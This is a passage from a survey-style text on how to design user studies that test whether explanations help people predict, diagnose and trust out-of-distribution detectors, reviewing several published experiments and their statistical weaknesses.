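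The detector's verdict is the best starting point for a study of explanations. A participant who has learned that the detector for airplanes, cats and trucks often accepts dogs has understood that detector correctly, even though it performs poorly. The input's origin and the classifier's answer matter when the study tests whether people can diagnose an error or make a good decision.

### Seven abilities

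A person who understands a detector might be able to do more than predict its verdict. The table lists seven abilities, each with a question that tests it and the score someone would get by guessing at random.

| Ability | Question for participants | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the verdict | Will the detector flag this image? | 50% |
| Ordering two inputs by score | Which of these two images gets the higher score? | 50% |
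| Recognising what the detector treats as normal | Which of these four charts describes the inputs it accepts for this class? | 25% |
| Naming a change that would reverse the verdict | Which of these four changes would get the image accepted? | 25% |
| Locating a fault | Who made a mistake: the classifier, the detector, both or neither? | 25% |
| Knowing which shifts the detector misses | Which of these four kinds of OOD image does it accept most often? | 25% |
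| Accepting or overriding the verdict correctly | Would you use the classifier's answer for this image? | 50% |

Participants who don't guess at random can beat these levels without understanding anything. For example, if a test contains only ID images and the detector accepts 95% of them, someone who always answers "no" to the first question gets 95% right. The researcher can prevent this by choosing equal numbers of flagged and accepted images.

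The horse that the classifier mistook for a collie, and that the energy detector then flagged, shows what each question involves in practice.

### Predicting verdicts and comparing scores

To test whether people can predict the verdict, the researcher shows them the horse and asks whether the detector will flag it. The detector's recorded verdict gives the right answer, which is yes.

The question is much easier if participants can see the classifier's label, "collie". Without it, someone who knows that horses were among the training classes would reasonably expect the detector to accept the image. With it, anyone can see that the classifier made a mistake and may guess that the detector flagged the image for that reason. A study that shows labels also needs mislabelled images that the detector accepted. Otherwise, participants could do well by assuming that the detector catches every mistake.

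People can order two inputs by score without knowing the threshold. Suppose the horse scores 3, an ordinary collie scores 6 and the threshold is 4. A participant who believes the threshold is 2 will wrongly expect the detector to accept the horse, but can still say that the collie scores higher. If people can order inputs but not predict verdicts, they have probably learned from the explanation what the detector responds to but not where the threshold is.

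The researcher finds the correct order of the two images by computing both scores. When the detector accepts one image and flags the other, the order follows from the verdicts, so pairs with the same verdict are more informative. For example, the researcher could pair the horse with an OOD scene that the classifier also labelled "collie" and the detector also flagged. Participants would have to judge which of the two is further from what the detector accepts.

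### Normal inputs and changes that reverse the verdict

To find out what participants think the detector treats as normal, a researcher could show them four bar charts and ask which is the ID profile for "collie". The three wrong charts are copies of the right one with some of the bars changed. But most people know that collies are furry, so they could pick the right chart without having learned anything about the detector.

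The class "horse" makes a better question. Choi and colleagues name its key concepts "round brown body" and "brown oval face of horse", but people know that horses can also be black, white or grey. Participants could see four horses of different colours and choose the one that best matches the horses the detector accepts. The class "dolphin" would also work well, because one of its two leading concepts is the wavy surface of the sea, so participants would have to learn that the water matters as well as the animal.

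The answer key should come from the detector, not the explanation. An explanation only approximates the detector's behaviour, so if the researcher took the right answers from the explanation, participants would get credit for repeating its errors.

To test the next ability, the researcher asks which change would make the detector accept the horse. The options might be a brown coat, a different background, a tighter crop or a sharper image. The brown coat looks like the best answer given the key concepts, but to be sure, the researcher has to make all four edited images and run the detector on them. The question is usable if exactly one change reverses the detector's decision.

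Participants could also answer in their own words. They would then have almost no chance of guessing correctly, but the researcher would have to produce and test every edit they suggest.

Two kinds of change could get the horse accepted, because the energy score counts evidence for any class. A brown coat might give the classifier strong evidence for "horse", while long fur and a narrow snout might give it strong evidence for "collie". A participant who suggests making the horse look more like a dog may therefore understand the detector well. A researcher who wants only answers that make the image look more like a horse should ask which change would get it accepted *as a horse*.

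### Faults and missed shifts

The classifier was clearly wrong about the horse, but whether the detector was also wrong depends on the standard. If the detector is judged by whether the image belongs to a training class, its flag was an error, because horses were among those classes, and the right answer is "both". Under the standard of Zhu and colleagues, the detector was right to reject an image that the classifier had mislabeled, so the right answer is "the classifier". Participants can't answer the question fairly unless the researcher tells them what counts as a detector mistake.

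Someone who has to repair the system needs to know which part to change. Choi and colleagues blame the classifier and suggest training it on more varied horses. A researcher could check this diagnosis by retraining the classifier that way, setting the threshold so that the detector accepts the same share of ID images as before, and testing the original photograph again. If the detector now accepts it, the diagnosis was probably right. The diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed, because Choi and colleagues describe the repair as a scenario and leave the use of explanations to improve detectors for future work.

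Since the classifier is the most common source of detection errors, a participant could score well by blaming it every time. The test should therefore include errors made by the detector alone, such as flagging a collie as out-of-distribution when the classifier has labelled it correctly.

The horse can't show whether people know which shifts the detector misses, because the detector flagged it. Seeing the detector flag a horse for not resembling a collie might even lead someone to conclude that it catches everything that isn't a collie, although it accepted the scene with fur. A follow-up question could describe four kinds of OOD image that the classifier labels "collie", such as furry objects, buildings, striped fabrics and blurred scenes, and ask which kind the detector accepts most often. The researcher can find the answer by running the detector on many images of each kind and comparing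 the acceptance rates.

The kinds of input have to be fairly narrow. Li and colleagues tested detectors on a collection of textures that researchers often use as OOD data. Every logit-based detector they tried did about as well as guessing on one class, "striped". A participant who learned that a detector catches most textures would be right on average but would wrongly expect it to catch striped ones.

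In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a small network on keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for OOD images, which they filled with cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as OOD but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes. A person who understood what the network had learned could have predicted this without seeing its output for any hamster images.

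### Accepting or overriding the verdict

Whether to override a flag depends on whether the classifier's answer is correct, so the researcher uses the true label to determine the right decision. For the horse, which the classifier labeled "collie", the right decision is to follow the flag and discard the label.

Almost everyone would answer this question correctly because they can recognise a horse. To learn how people use the detector, a study needs images whose labels they can't easily check themselves, such as medical images or photos of unfamiliar species. People can also make the right decision for the wrong reason. A participant might discard the label "collie" because they believe the classifier has never seen a horse.

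If some errors are worse than others, that affects the decision too. If acting on a wrong label is ten times as bad as having an expert examine the image, it makes sense to override the flag only when the probability that the label is wrong is below 10%. A participant can make a sensible decision and still be unlucky, because the label in any single case is either right or wrong. A fairer answer key would use the share of wrong labels among many similar images that the detector flagged.

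### Why each answer needs a confidence rating

A participant who says that the classifier has never seen a horse may be guessing or certain. The answer gets the same score either way, but a participant who is certain is much more likely to act on it. Asking for a confidence rating with each answer lets the researcher tell a gap in knowledge from a firm misconception.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues found that participants held many firm misconceptions. They tested explanations of two classifiers that predict a person's risk of disease, a logistic regression and a decision tree. Both were simple enough for the explanations to describe them exactly, so participants' errors could not have come from inaccurate explanations.

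The 200 participants, mostly people with little or no knowledge of machine learning, each saw four explanations:

- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction changes when two features vary and the rest stay the same
- a counterfactual, written as a sentence
- the model itself, as an equation or a tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of the statements. For example, the bar chart shows whether glucose is the most important feature, but not whether a higher insulin level raises or lowers the predicted risk, so the right answer to a statement about the direction of insulin's effect is "cannot infer".

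When the explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, 85% of participants answered correctly with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. When it didn't, the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements on average, although it was the right answer for four.

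The confidence ratings make this more worrying. People who answered correctly were more confident than people who answered wrongly on statements that the explanation settled, but less confident on the other statements. This difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the model itself, but not for the map or the counterfactual.

Part of the difference may come from the wording. Some people who chose "cannot infer" may have reported low confidence because the phrase sounds like an admission of doubt, even though they were sure that the explanation left the question open. But Xuan and colleagues found that the least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times compared with 1.875), so the effect is probably small.

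Participants found the bar chart and the map easier to understand than the other two explanations, but they were worse at noticing what the chart and map left out than what the counterfactual left out. This comparison between formats is less certain than the general finding, because each explanation needed its own statements and some may have been harder than others. The study also tested classifiers with at most seven features, which are much simpler than an image classifier with an OOD detector.

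Still, explanations of detectors leave out a great deal, and the same kind of question would suit them well. A participant looking at the bar chart for the horse could judge these three statements:

1. The horse's score for "furry dog skin" differs from the average for accepted collies.
2. The classifier's training data contained no horses.
3. The detector would accept the image if its score for "furry dog skin" rose to the average.

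A participant can judge only the first statement from the chart. The second is false, but the chart doesn't show that. Whether the third is true depends on the other concepts and on the detector's threshold, which the chart omits. A participant who confidently answers "true" to the second and third has read the bars correctly but drawn the wrong conclusions from them.

A single confidence rating at the end of the study would not be enough. Xuan and colleagues found that participants who scored well and those who scored badly reported similar confidence on average, so an overall rating would do little to identify who had misunderstood. Ratings for individual answers can at least show which misconceptions people hold most firmly.

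### What developers, operators and safety assessors need

A study doesn't have to test all seven abilities, because different users need different ones. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review how people use detectors over the lifetime of systems such as self-driving cars and robots. They describe the work at each stage but not the understanding it requires, so matching the work to the seven abilities takes some inference.

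Developers study flagged inputs to find gaps in the training data. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the possible causes of a flag with a system that recognises traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions that a car for the European market was designed for. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how the developers set up the training. More images of European signs could fix the shortage of rare signs, but they could not fix the problem with Chinese signs and may not fix one caused by the training setup.

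Developers therefore most need to be able to locate a fault, and a study could offer these causes as answers instead of just "the classifier" and "the detector". They also benefit from recognising what the detector treats as normal. If they notice that it mostly accepts brown horses, they know which photographs to add. Predicting a single verdict is less useful to them, since they can run the detector, but it is still a good way to check whether they understand it.

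An operator has to act while the system is running. According to Hodge and colleagues, a system commonly responds to a flag by asking a human operator to intervene or by switching to a safe fallback mode with reduced performance. Since the operator can already see the detector's output, a study should mainly measure whether they accept or override it correctly. It should also measure whether they know which shifts the detector misses, because no alert will appear for those.

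An operator may need less diagnostic detail than a developer. In the horse example, the operator doesn't need to know whether the classifier has never seen horses or has mistaken this one for a dog, because the label is useless either way. But Hodge and colleagues point out that a car may need to handle a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen before, although a detector could flag both. A study should include pairs like this and ask operators what they would do in each case, not only whether they trust the flag.

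Safety assessors decide whether there is enough evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Developers present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument backed by documents about the system and its operating environment. Hodge and colleagues recommend measurable requirements for the detector, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate. They also criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%, and an OOD input isn't necessarily dangerous.

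The same caution applies to scores in a study of assessors. An assessor could correctly predict 99 of 100 verdicts but wrongly expect the detector to flag an image of a person lying in the road. Despite an almost perfect score, that assessor could approve an unsafe car. Assessors most need to know which shifts the detector misses, so the researcher should report results separately for each kind of shift, starting with the ones that could hurt somebody.

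## Asking people to predict the detector's verdict

People can often predict many of a detector's verdicts without any explanation, so a forward simulation study has to measure how much the explanations improve their predictions. Hase and Bansal (2020) developed a procedure for this in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They designed it for classifiers, but other researchers have since used it with detectors.

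### The four phases

With a detector for animal photographs, the procedure would work like this:

1. Participants study a set of photographs with the detector's verdicts but no explanations.
2. They predict the verdicts for a set of new photographs, without looking back at the first set.
3. They return to the photographs from phase 1, which now come with explanations.
4. They predict the verdicts for the photographs from phase 2 again, still without explanations.

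The result is the change in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions:

$$\text{Explanation effect} = \text{Accuracy in phase 4} - \text{Accuracy in phase 2}$$

As in the study by Colin and colleagues, the test photographs come without explanations, because an explanation could give away the answer. For example, LIME, a method that estimates how much each word or feature contributed to an output, also displays the model's predicted probability.

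Hase and Bansal balanced their inputs by whether the model was right, so that people couldn't succeed by guessing the true label. For a detector, half of the test photographs would be ones it misclassified. Someone who could perfectly tell ID from OOD photographs, but knew nothing about the detector, would then score 50%.

They used the procedure to test five kinds of explanation on two classifiers, one that labels film reviews as positive or negative and another that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. None of the five explanations significantly improved forward simulation. The largest gain, with LIME, was 5.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

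### An anomaly detector for product reviews

*Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas, 2023) uses the same four phases with an anomaly detector and many more people. The detector flags Amazon reviews unrelated to the product. Like an OOD detector, it learns only from normal data, but it has no paired classifier.

A language model turns each review into 768 numbers. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, is trained on the numbers for reviews of chocolate bars. It reconstructs similar reviews well and others badly, so the detector flags a review if the reconstruction error is too large. The anomalous reviews were of other products, such as coloured pencils and a gaming mouse.

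The participants were students, professors and staff at the researchers' university. They studied 20 reviews with the detector's verdicts, predicted the verdicts for ten new ones, saw the first 20 again with explanations, and then predicted the same ten verdicts again. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- **Term frequency** points out words that are common in normal reviews of chocolate bars, or notes that the review contains none.
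- **SHAP** lists the five words that most influenced the detector's output, based on Shapley values.
- **GPT-3**, an early large language model, wrote a short justification of the verdict.

None of them helped much:

| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term frequency | 78 | 76.2% | 72.8% | −3.4 |
| SHAP | 89 | 72.4% | 71.9% | −0.5 |
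| GPT-3 | 77 | 69.7% | 70.1% | +0.4 |

The three groups add up to 244 people, although Novoa-Paradela and colleagues give the total as 241. They don't explain the difference, but it is too small to affect the averages much.

The change in accuracy varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 13 to 14 points. The paper reports no significance tests, but these figures give approximate 95% confidence intervals of −6.2 to −0.6 points for term frequency, −3.4 to +2.4 for SHAP and −2.8 to +3.6 for GPT-3. An average improvement of more than 4 points is therefore unlikely with any of the three, at least on these ten reviews. The average drop for term frequency means one extra wrong answer for every three participants.

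Novoa-Paradela and colleagues also compared participants by field of study. Only the 33 people from the natural sciences improved, by 4.5 points on average. With so few people and several fields to compare, this result could easily be due to chance.

In the second part of the study, all participants saw eight reviews with all three explanations and ranked the explanations by how well each helped them understand the verdict. Term frequency had the best average rank, 1.6, even though its users had lost the most accuracy. GPT-3 averaged 1.7 and SHAP 2.1.

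### Why the explanations made so little difference

Participants could predict most of the detector's verdicts without an explanation. Anyone who reads a review about comfortable mouse buttons can tell that it isn't about chocolate, and the detector was usually right too. In a separate test with equal numbers of normal and anomalous reviews, it reached an F1 score of 92.1%, getting about 8% of them wrong. A participant who ignored the detector and asked only whether each review was about chocolate bars could get about nine out of ten right, so an explanation could hardly improve their score. A study can avoid this by choosing inputs on which people's own judgement differs from the detector's verdict.

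Participants scored only 70% to 76% before seeing explanations, so their judgement differed from the detector's more often than this suggests. Generic reviews may be one reason. "Great product, would buy again" could describe any product, and the researchers' definition counts such reviews as anomalous. But they trained the detector on reviews of chocolate bars without removing the generic ones, so it may have learned to accept them. If so, a good explanation could have taught participants that the detector accepts generic reviews.

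Novoa-Paradela and colleagues mention ambiguous reviews as one possible cause of the weak result. Another possible cause is that some participants kept using their own criteria, even though they were told several times in the survey to predict the detector's behaviour instead.

Two of the three formats also revealed little about the detector. GPT-3 received the review and the verdict but had no access to the detector, so it could only produce a plausible reason. For a review that called the bars filling and perfect for breakfast, it gave the reason that the text mentions positive attributes of the product, which a reader could have come up with alone. The term frequency explanations came from word counts in normal reviews, although the detector doesn't count words. Only SHAP traced the detector's output back to the words of the review, and participants saw only the top five.

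Participants saw the 20 learning reviews and the ten test reviews twice, so practice might have raised their scores or boredom might have lowered them. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues nevertheless write that, by design, any improvement could come only from the explanations. If practice added 3 points and confusing explanations removed 3, the measured effect would be zero. To separate the effect of the explanations from that of repetition, the study would have needed a group that went through all four phases without explanations. Hase and Bansal's original procedure has the same weakness.

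The group that later saw term frequency explanations also started 6.5 points ahead of the GPT-3 group. Everyone had seen the same reviews and no explanations at that point, so the gap came from chance or from differences between the people in each group. By the second test, the gap had shrunk to 2.7 points. Part of the term frequency group's drop may therefore be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to fall when people retake a test.

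### Detectors of machine-generated text

People have less intuition about some detectors than about reviews of chocolate bars. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) studies programs that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. These programs are two-class classifiers, not OOD detectors, but they raise a similar problem because most people don't know which features they use.

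The participants were 36 students with a background in computer science. Each worked with one of three detectors and one of three explanation methods (SHAP, LIME or Anchor), so each method had 12 participants. Anchor gives rules, for example that the detector labels a document containing the word "delve" as "machine" in 70% of cases.

Schoenegger and colleagues used the four phases but chose the documents differently. A few random texts might have so little in common that nobody could apply what they had learned. The researchers therefore matched each of the 18 test documents with a learning document that had a similar explanation. This gave the explanations a better chance than they would have in ordinary use, but the results were still poor:

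| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 0.006 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 1.000 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 0.551 |

People who saw LIME explanations became almost 10 points less accurate at predicting the detector's verdict, and their accuracy fell with all three detectors. The p-value probably makes this drop look more certain than it is, because the significance test treats 216 predictions as independent when they came from only 12 people.

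Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't easily separate the effect of explanations from the effect of growing familiarity with the texts. But all three groups repeated the test, so familiarity doesn't explain why the LIME group did so much worse than the SHAP group. The researchers suspect that the length of the explanations played a part, since LIME shows only the ten most influential words and SHAP gives a score for every word.

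LIME's explanations may also have been wrong. Schoenegger and colleagues mixed sentences by people and machines into single documents, then checked whether the word with the highest importance came from a sentence that matched the detector's verdict. It did 69.2% of the time with SHAP but only 54.6% with LIME, which was no better than assigning importance at random (56.5%). Participants didn't notice the problem and rated LIME the most useful of the three methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the experiments by Colin and colleagues, concludes from the group shown unrelated heatmaps that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

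The baseline scores are also informative. Averaged over the three groups that worked with each detector, participants' accuracy before they saw explanations was:

| Detector | How often the detector was right | How often people predicted its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| DetectGPT | 74% | 81% |
| Guo | 99% | 75% |
| Solaiman | 92% | 64% |

The least accurate detector was the easiest to predict. The documents differed between detectors, which may partly explain this result. Even so, it shows that researchers can't estimate the baseline from a detector's accuracy and have to measure it by testing people.

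These baselines also reflect more than people's own judgement, because participants had already seen 18 verdicts in this study and 20 in the study of product reviews before making their first predictions. To measure what people would answer from intuition alone, a researcher has to ask them before they see any verdicts.

### Learning a rule or comparing two examples

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) had much better results in an earlier study, *Getting a CLUE*. They asked people to predict whether a neural network would be uncertain about an input. The network rejected the roughly 20% of test inputs it was most uncertain about. Rejecting uncertain inputs resembles OOD detection, but a network can also be uncertain about a familiar input that falls between two classes.

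CLUE stands for Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations. It takes an input that the network is uncertain about and looks for a small change that would make the network certain. It uses a generative model, which turns a short code *z* into a realistic input *x(z)*, and searches for the code that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = H\big(y \mid x(z)\big) + d\big(x(z), x_0\big)$$

Here *H* is the network's uncertainty about its answer *y*, and *d* is the distance to the original input *x*₀. The result is a similar input that the network is more certain about, which the user can compare with the original.

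Participants in the study saw an example labelled "uncertain" beside one labelled "certain", then predicted which label a third case would get. They answered 18 such questions, half about students' academic performance and half about defendants' risk of reoffending. The survey had four versions, which differed only in where the certain examples came from. Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version. CLUE generated the certain examples in the first version, and a person picked similar real cases for the second. The third used random real cases, and the fourth used local sensitivity, which takes a single step from the uncertain example in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest.

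With CLUE, participants were right 82.2% of the time, about 20 points more often than with random examples:

| Source of the certain example | All cases | Cases the network was certain about | Cases it was uncertain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

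The last two columns suggest how participants reached their answers. With random examples, they recognised every uncertain case but got more than two thirds of the certain ones wrong, so they must have answered "uncertain" almost every time. The way the researchers built the questions explains this pattern. Someone in a pilot study had matched each test case with a similar uncertain example, so the two always looked alike, whatever the right answer was. A random certain example usually looked like neither the test case nor the uncertain example.

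CLUE's certain examples are close to the uncertain ones by design, so they also tend to resemble the test case. Participants could look at the few features that differed between the two examples and check which example the test case matched. In one published question, all three cases were men under 25 facing a misdemeanour charge. The man in the uncertain example had reoffended and had a prior conviction. Neither was true of the other two men, so a participant would naturally answer "certain".

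Antorán and colleagues call this task a local test. Participants don't need to know whether prior convictions generally make the network uncertain, because every question comes with its own pair of examples. The result shows that CLUE's pairs help people compare similar cases, but participants might have done no better than guessing on a new case without a pair.

A test that shows people a flagged and an accepted example for each new input would provide little evidence about whether they can predict an OOD detector's verdicts on their own. A system that can find these examples can also run the detector on the input and show the verdict. Comparing the input with the examples is still useful to someone who wants to know which of its features matter.

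The examples chosen by a person worked hardly better than random ones, so displays that rely on real examples, such as Stoica and colleagues' rows of training images, may have the same problem. But the person could choose only from a random selection of cases, while Stoica and colleagues' method can search for the closest training images in each class.

A small follow-up study with handwritten digits is better evidence that people can learn a rule. Antorán and colleagues trained a network on fours, sevens and nines after removing most sevens with a dash through the stem and most fours with a closed top. The network was then often uncertain about dashed sevens and closed fours. Participants saw five labelled examples and predicted whether the network would be certain about each of ten new digits. One group also saw how CLUE would change the uncertain examples, for instance by removing the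 dash from a seven.

The group with CLUE was right 88% of the time and the other group 67%. Participants had to apply what they saw in a few examples to new digits, so they probably learned something about dashes and closed tops. The task is also close to OOD detection, because the network was uncertain about kinds of digits that were almost absent from its training data. But each group had only five people, and the researchers had planted two simple patterns for them to find.

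### Predicting the effect of an edit

Counterfactual simulation tests more directly whether people know which features matter. Hase and Bansal had participants predict a model's output for an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of its output for the original input. Only one explanation method significantly improved people's predictions. It compares the input with a similar prototype from the training data, and it raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points from an average baseline of 63.1%.

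Heatmaps did less well in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023). The study used an image classifier that detects buses and trains. Participants studied 32 pairs of images, each a photograph and a copy with a large blurred rectangle, along with the classifier's output for both. They then answered 12 questions about whether blurring part of a new photograph would change the output.

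Im and colleagues tested two common heatmap methods, SmoothGrad and GradCAM, and an artificial "oracle" heatmap. The oracle highlighted a vehicle if the classifier had detected a bus or train and the picture contained one, and showed a random pattern if it had detected neither. This was meant to convey that blurring the vehicle could change a positive answer, while no blur would change a negative one. Some groups saw heatmaps only while they were learning, and others also saw them during the test:

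| Heatmap | Seen only while learning | Also seen during the test |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 54.2% | 68.1% |

The group without heatmaps scored 56.9%, and none of the six results differs significantly from that. But the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. It had 42 participants after one exclusion, about six per group, and each average has a margin of error of 10 to 12 points. Even without a correction for multiple comparisons, two groups would have had to differ by about 16 points to be significantly different, so the study could easily have missed a 10-point improvement.

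In their written comments, 83.3% of participants who saw no heatmaps described the simple rule that blurring never changed a negative answer. Only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or GradCAM and 33.3% of those with the oracle did so. The heatmaps may have distracted participants from a pattern visible in the outputs alone. One participant with GradCAM thought the main problem was the angle of the vehicle.

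However, knowing the rule did not make people good at the test. Half of the questions showed photographs without a bus or train. If the classifier gave a negative answer for all of these, someone who applied the rule there and guessed on the rest would score 75%. The group without heatmaps scored only 56.9%, so people had either noticed the rule too late or failed to use it.

People also worked differently depending on whether they could see the heatmap during the test. Among those who had seen heatmaps only while learning, 38.9% mentioned looking for similar examples, compared with 5.6% of those who also had them during the test. The second group mostly described reading each heatmap by itself. Keeping the explanation visible therefore tests whether people can read it, while removing it tests what they remember and can apply.

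With an OOD detector, the blur itself could trigger a flag. Participants could also make the edits themselves. Hase and Bansal decided against this because it is harder to do at scale, but *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a study in which participants use sliders to edit the inputs to an AI system for tabular data. In ten trials, they choose one attribute and change it as little as possible to get a different output. With a detector, the sliders could start at the values of a flagged input, and the program could run the detector on the participant's edited version, so the researcher wouldn't have to prepare an answer key.

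### Newer tests with classifiers

*Rules or Weights?* also measures the baseline differently. In each of its ten forward simulation trials, participants predict the output without an explanation, predict it again with the explanation, and then see the correct answer. This gives a baseline for every input. But the explanation may reveal the answer, and from the second trial on, the baseline includes what people have learned from earlier explanations. *VisionLogic* (2025) uses the same design as Colin and colleagues, with a separate control group and no explanations during the test. This avoids both problems, but it means comparing different people.

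Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, went further and removed almost all influence of intuition. Their 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would assign an artificial time series to "Class A" or "Class B". The series had no meaning outside the experiment, so participants couldn't use knowledge or common sense to guess the class. Heatmaps marked the part of the series on which the AI based its classification. After 20 practice trials with feedback, participants made 20 predictions without it, with the heatmaps still in view.

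Baer and colleagues had created the data and the AI's answers, so they knew the correct explanation for each curve and could make the heatmaps wrong by a chosen amount. In four groups, the marked region overlapped with the correct one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants predicted less accurately at 70% overlap than at 100%, but no less accurately at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

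Even with perfectly correct heatmaps, only some participants predicted the AI's answers well above chance. Many didn't learn the pattern even when reliance on their own judgement wasn't a problem either. This suggests that these two problems don't fully explain the earlier poor results.

Some participants in the study predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. In Im and colleagues' study, by contrast, people described a correct rule but predicted poorly. Researchers who ask only for predictions, or only for descriptions, would misjudge one of these groups.

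Less accurate heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well, instead of making everyone slightly worse. This may not be visible in an average score. If a quarter of participants understand a detector perfectly and score 100%, while the rest guess and score 50%, the average is 62.5%, the same as if everyone understood a little and scored 62.5%. If the detector's operators resembled these participants, three out of four would be unable to predict what it would flag. Studies should therefore also report the distribution of individual scores.

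## Asking people to judge when a verdict or a model can be trusted

An operator who sees a flag needs to decide whether to discard the classifier's answer, not to predict the flag. Before that, somebody had to decide whether the system was good enough to use at all. Researchers study the operator's decision by showing participants one output at a time and asking them to accept or override it. They study the earlier decision by showing participants a sample of a model's outputs and asking them to rate whether the model is fit for use.

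Both designs are closer to real use than forward simulation, but participants can often do well by recognising what is in a picture, without learning anything about the system.

### What each design measures

When participants rate a whole model, the researcher gets one answer per participant for each model, and the right answer depends on where the model will be used. A classifier trained to recognize ten dog breeds may suit a breeder who keeps only those ten but not an animal shelter. The researcher therefore has to tell participants what inputs the model will receive.

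When participants accept or override individual outputs, each participant gives many answers, and the researcher can check each one against the true label. But a participant can score well just by following the detector. Suppose the detector flags 50 of 100 images, and the classifier's label is wrong for 40 of the flagged images and 10 of the accepted ones. A participant who discards every flagged label and uses all the others makes 80 correct decisions. The other 20 images show whether the participant knows when not to follow the detector, so the researcher should report results on those images separately.

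It also helps to record what people would have decided without the system. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with 70.8% accuracy alone and 82.6% with help from a language model. When a physician was wrong alone and the model's advice was right, they adopted the advice 64.3% of the time. When they were right alone and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time.

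A study of a detector could likewise ask participants to decide whether to use the classifier's label, then show them the detector's verdict and ask them to decide again. The researcher would count how often a flag makes people drop a wrong label and how often they keep a correct label despite a flag. Some participants would see only the verdict, and others would also see an explanation. If the explanation merely makes the detector more persuasive, people who see it will drop more wrong labels but also more correct ones.

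### Rejecting a model because of its labels

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to play the role of a quality tester at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported experience with machine learning. For each model, they saw photographs of four dog breeds with the model's labels and heatmaps. They rated whether the model was ready to be sold, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason for their rating.

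The heatmaps came from three methods: Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. There were five conditions:

- a normal classifier for ten dog breeds
- a classifier whose last layer the researchers had reset to random values
- a classifier trained on random labels
- a classifier trained on images in which each breed always had the same background, such as a canyon for beagles
- the normal classifier, applied to breeds that were not in its training data

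In the last condition, which used OOD inputs, participants did not recommend the model, and the main reason they gave was its wrong labels. The type of heatmap made no significant difference to their ratings (p = 0.109).

It is unsurprising that the labels determined participants' judgments. None of the ten names fits an eleventh breed, so every label in this condition was wrong. Participants could spot the mistakes without the heatmaps if they knew something about dogs, and the short guide to the ten breeds they had seen made this easier.

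The same problem affects any study that shows class labels next to new kinds of object. For example, the classifier that Choi and colleagues used labels about 92% of its ID test images correctly. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of such images and images of new kinds of object. A participant who recognises every object and answers "OOD" whenever the label is wrong would be right 96% of the time, without looking at any explanation. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the label. For familiar objects with a changed appearance, the label can instead mislead people, because the classifier may correctly label an image that the detector flags.

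Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on labels instead of heatmaps. The condition with matching backgrounds complicates this conclusion. The test images had the same backgrounds as the training images, so the classifier's labels were probably correct and participants had to look for other signs of a problem. Their average ratings differed considerably between the heatmap methods:

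| Heatmap | Normal classifier | Classifier trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Participants rated the faulty classifier at least 1.5 points lower than the normal one when they saw Gradient or SmoothGrad heatmaps, but slightly higher when they saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps. People therefore did use the heatmaps when the labels gave them no reason to reject the model. Even with Gradient and SmoothGrad, some participants recommended the faulty model.

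The study tests whether people can judge a classifier, and it included no OOD detector. Its OOD condition mostly tests whether participants know dog breeds. The normal and OOD conditions used the same classifier, so participants who rejected it in the OOD condition had noticed that it was the wrong model for those dogs, rather than found a defect in it. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might rely less on labels in a task they know nothing about.

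### How similar the heatmaps look

Adebayo and colleagues also measured whether heatmaps change when a model receives inputs it was not trained on. For each image of clothing, they made one heatmap with a model trained on clothing and another with a model trained on something else. They compared the two using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The table gives the average similarity over 190 images for the three methods from the user study.

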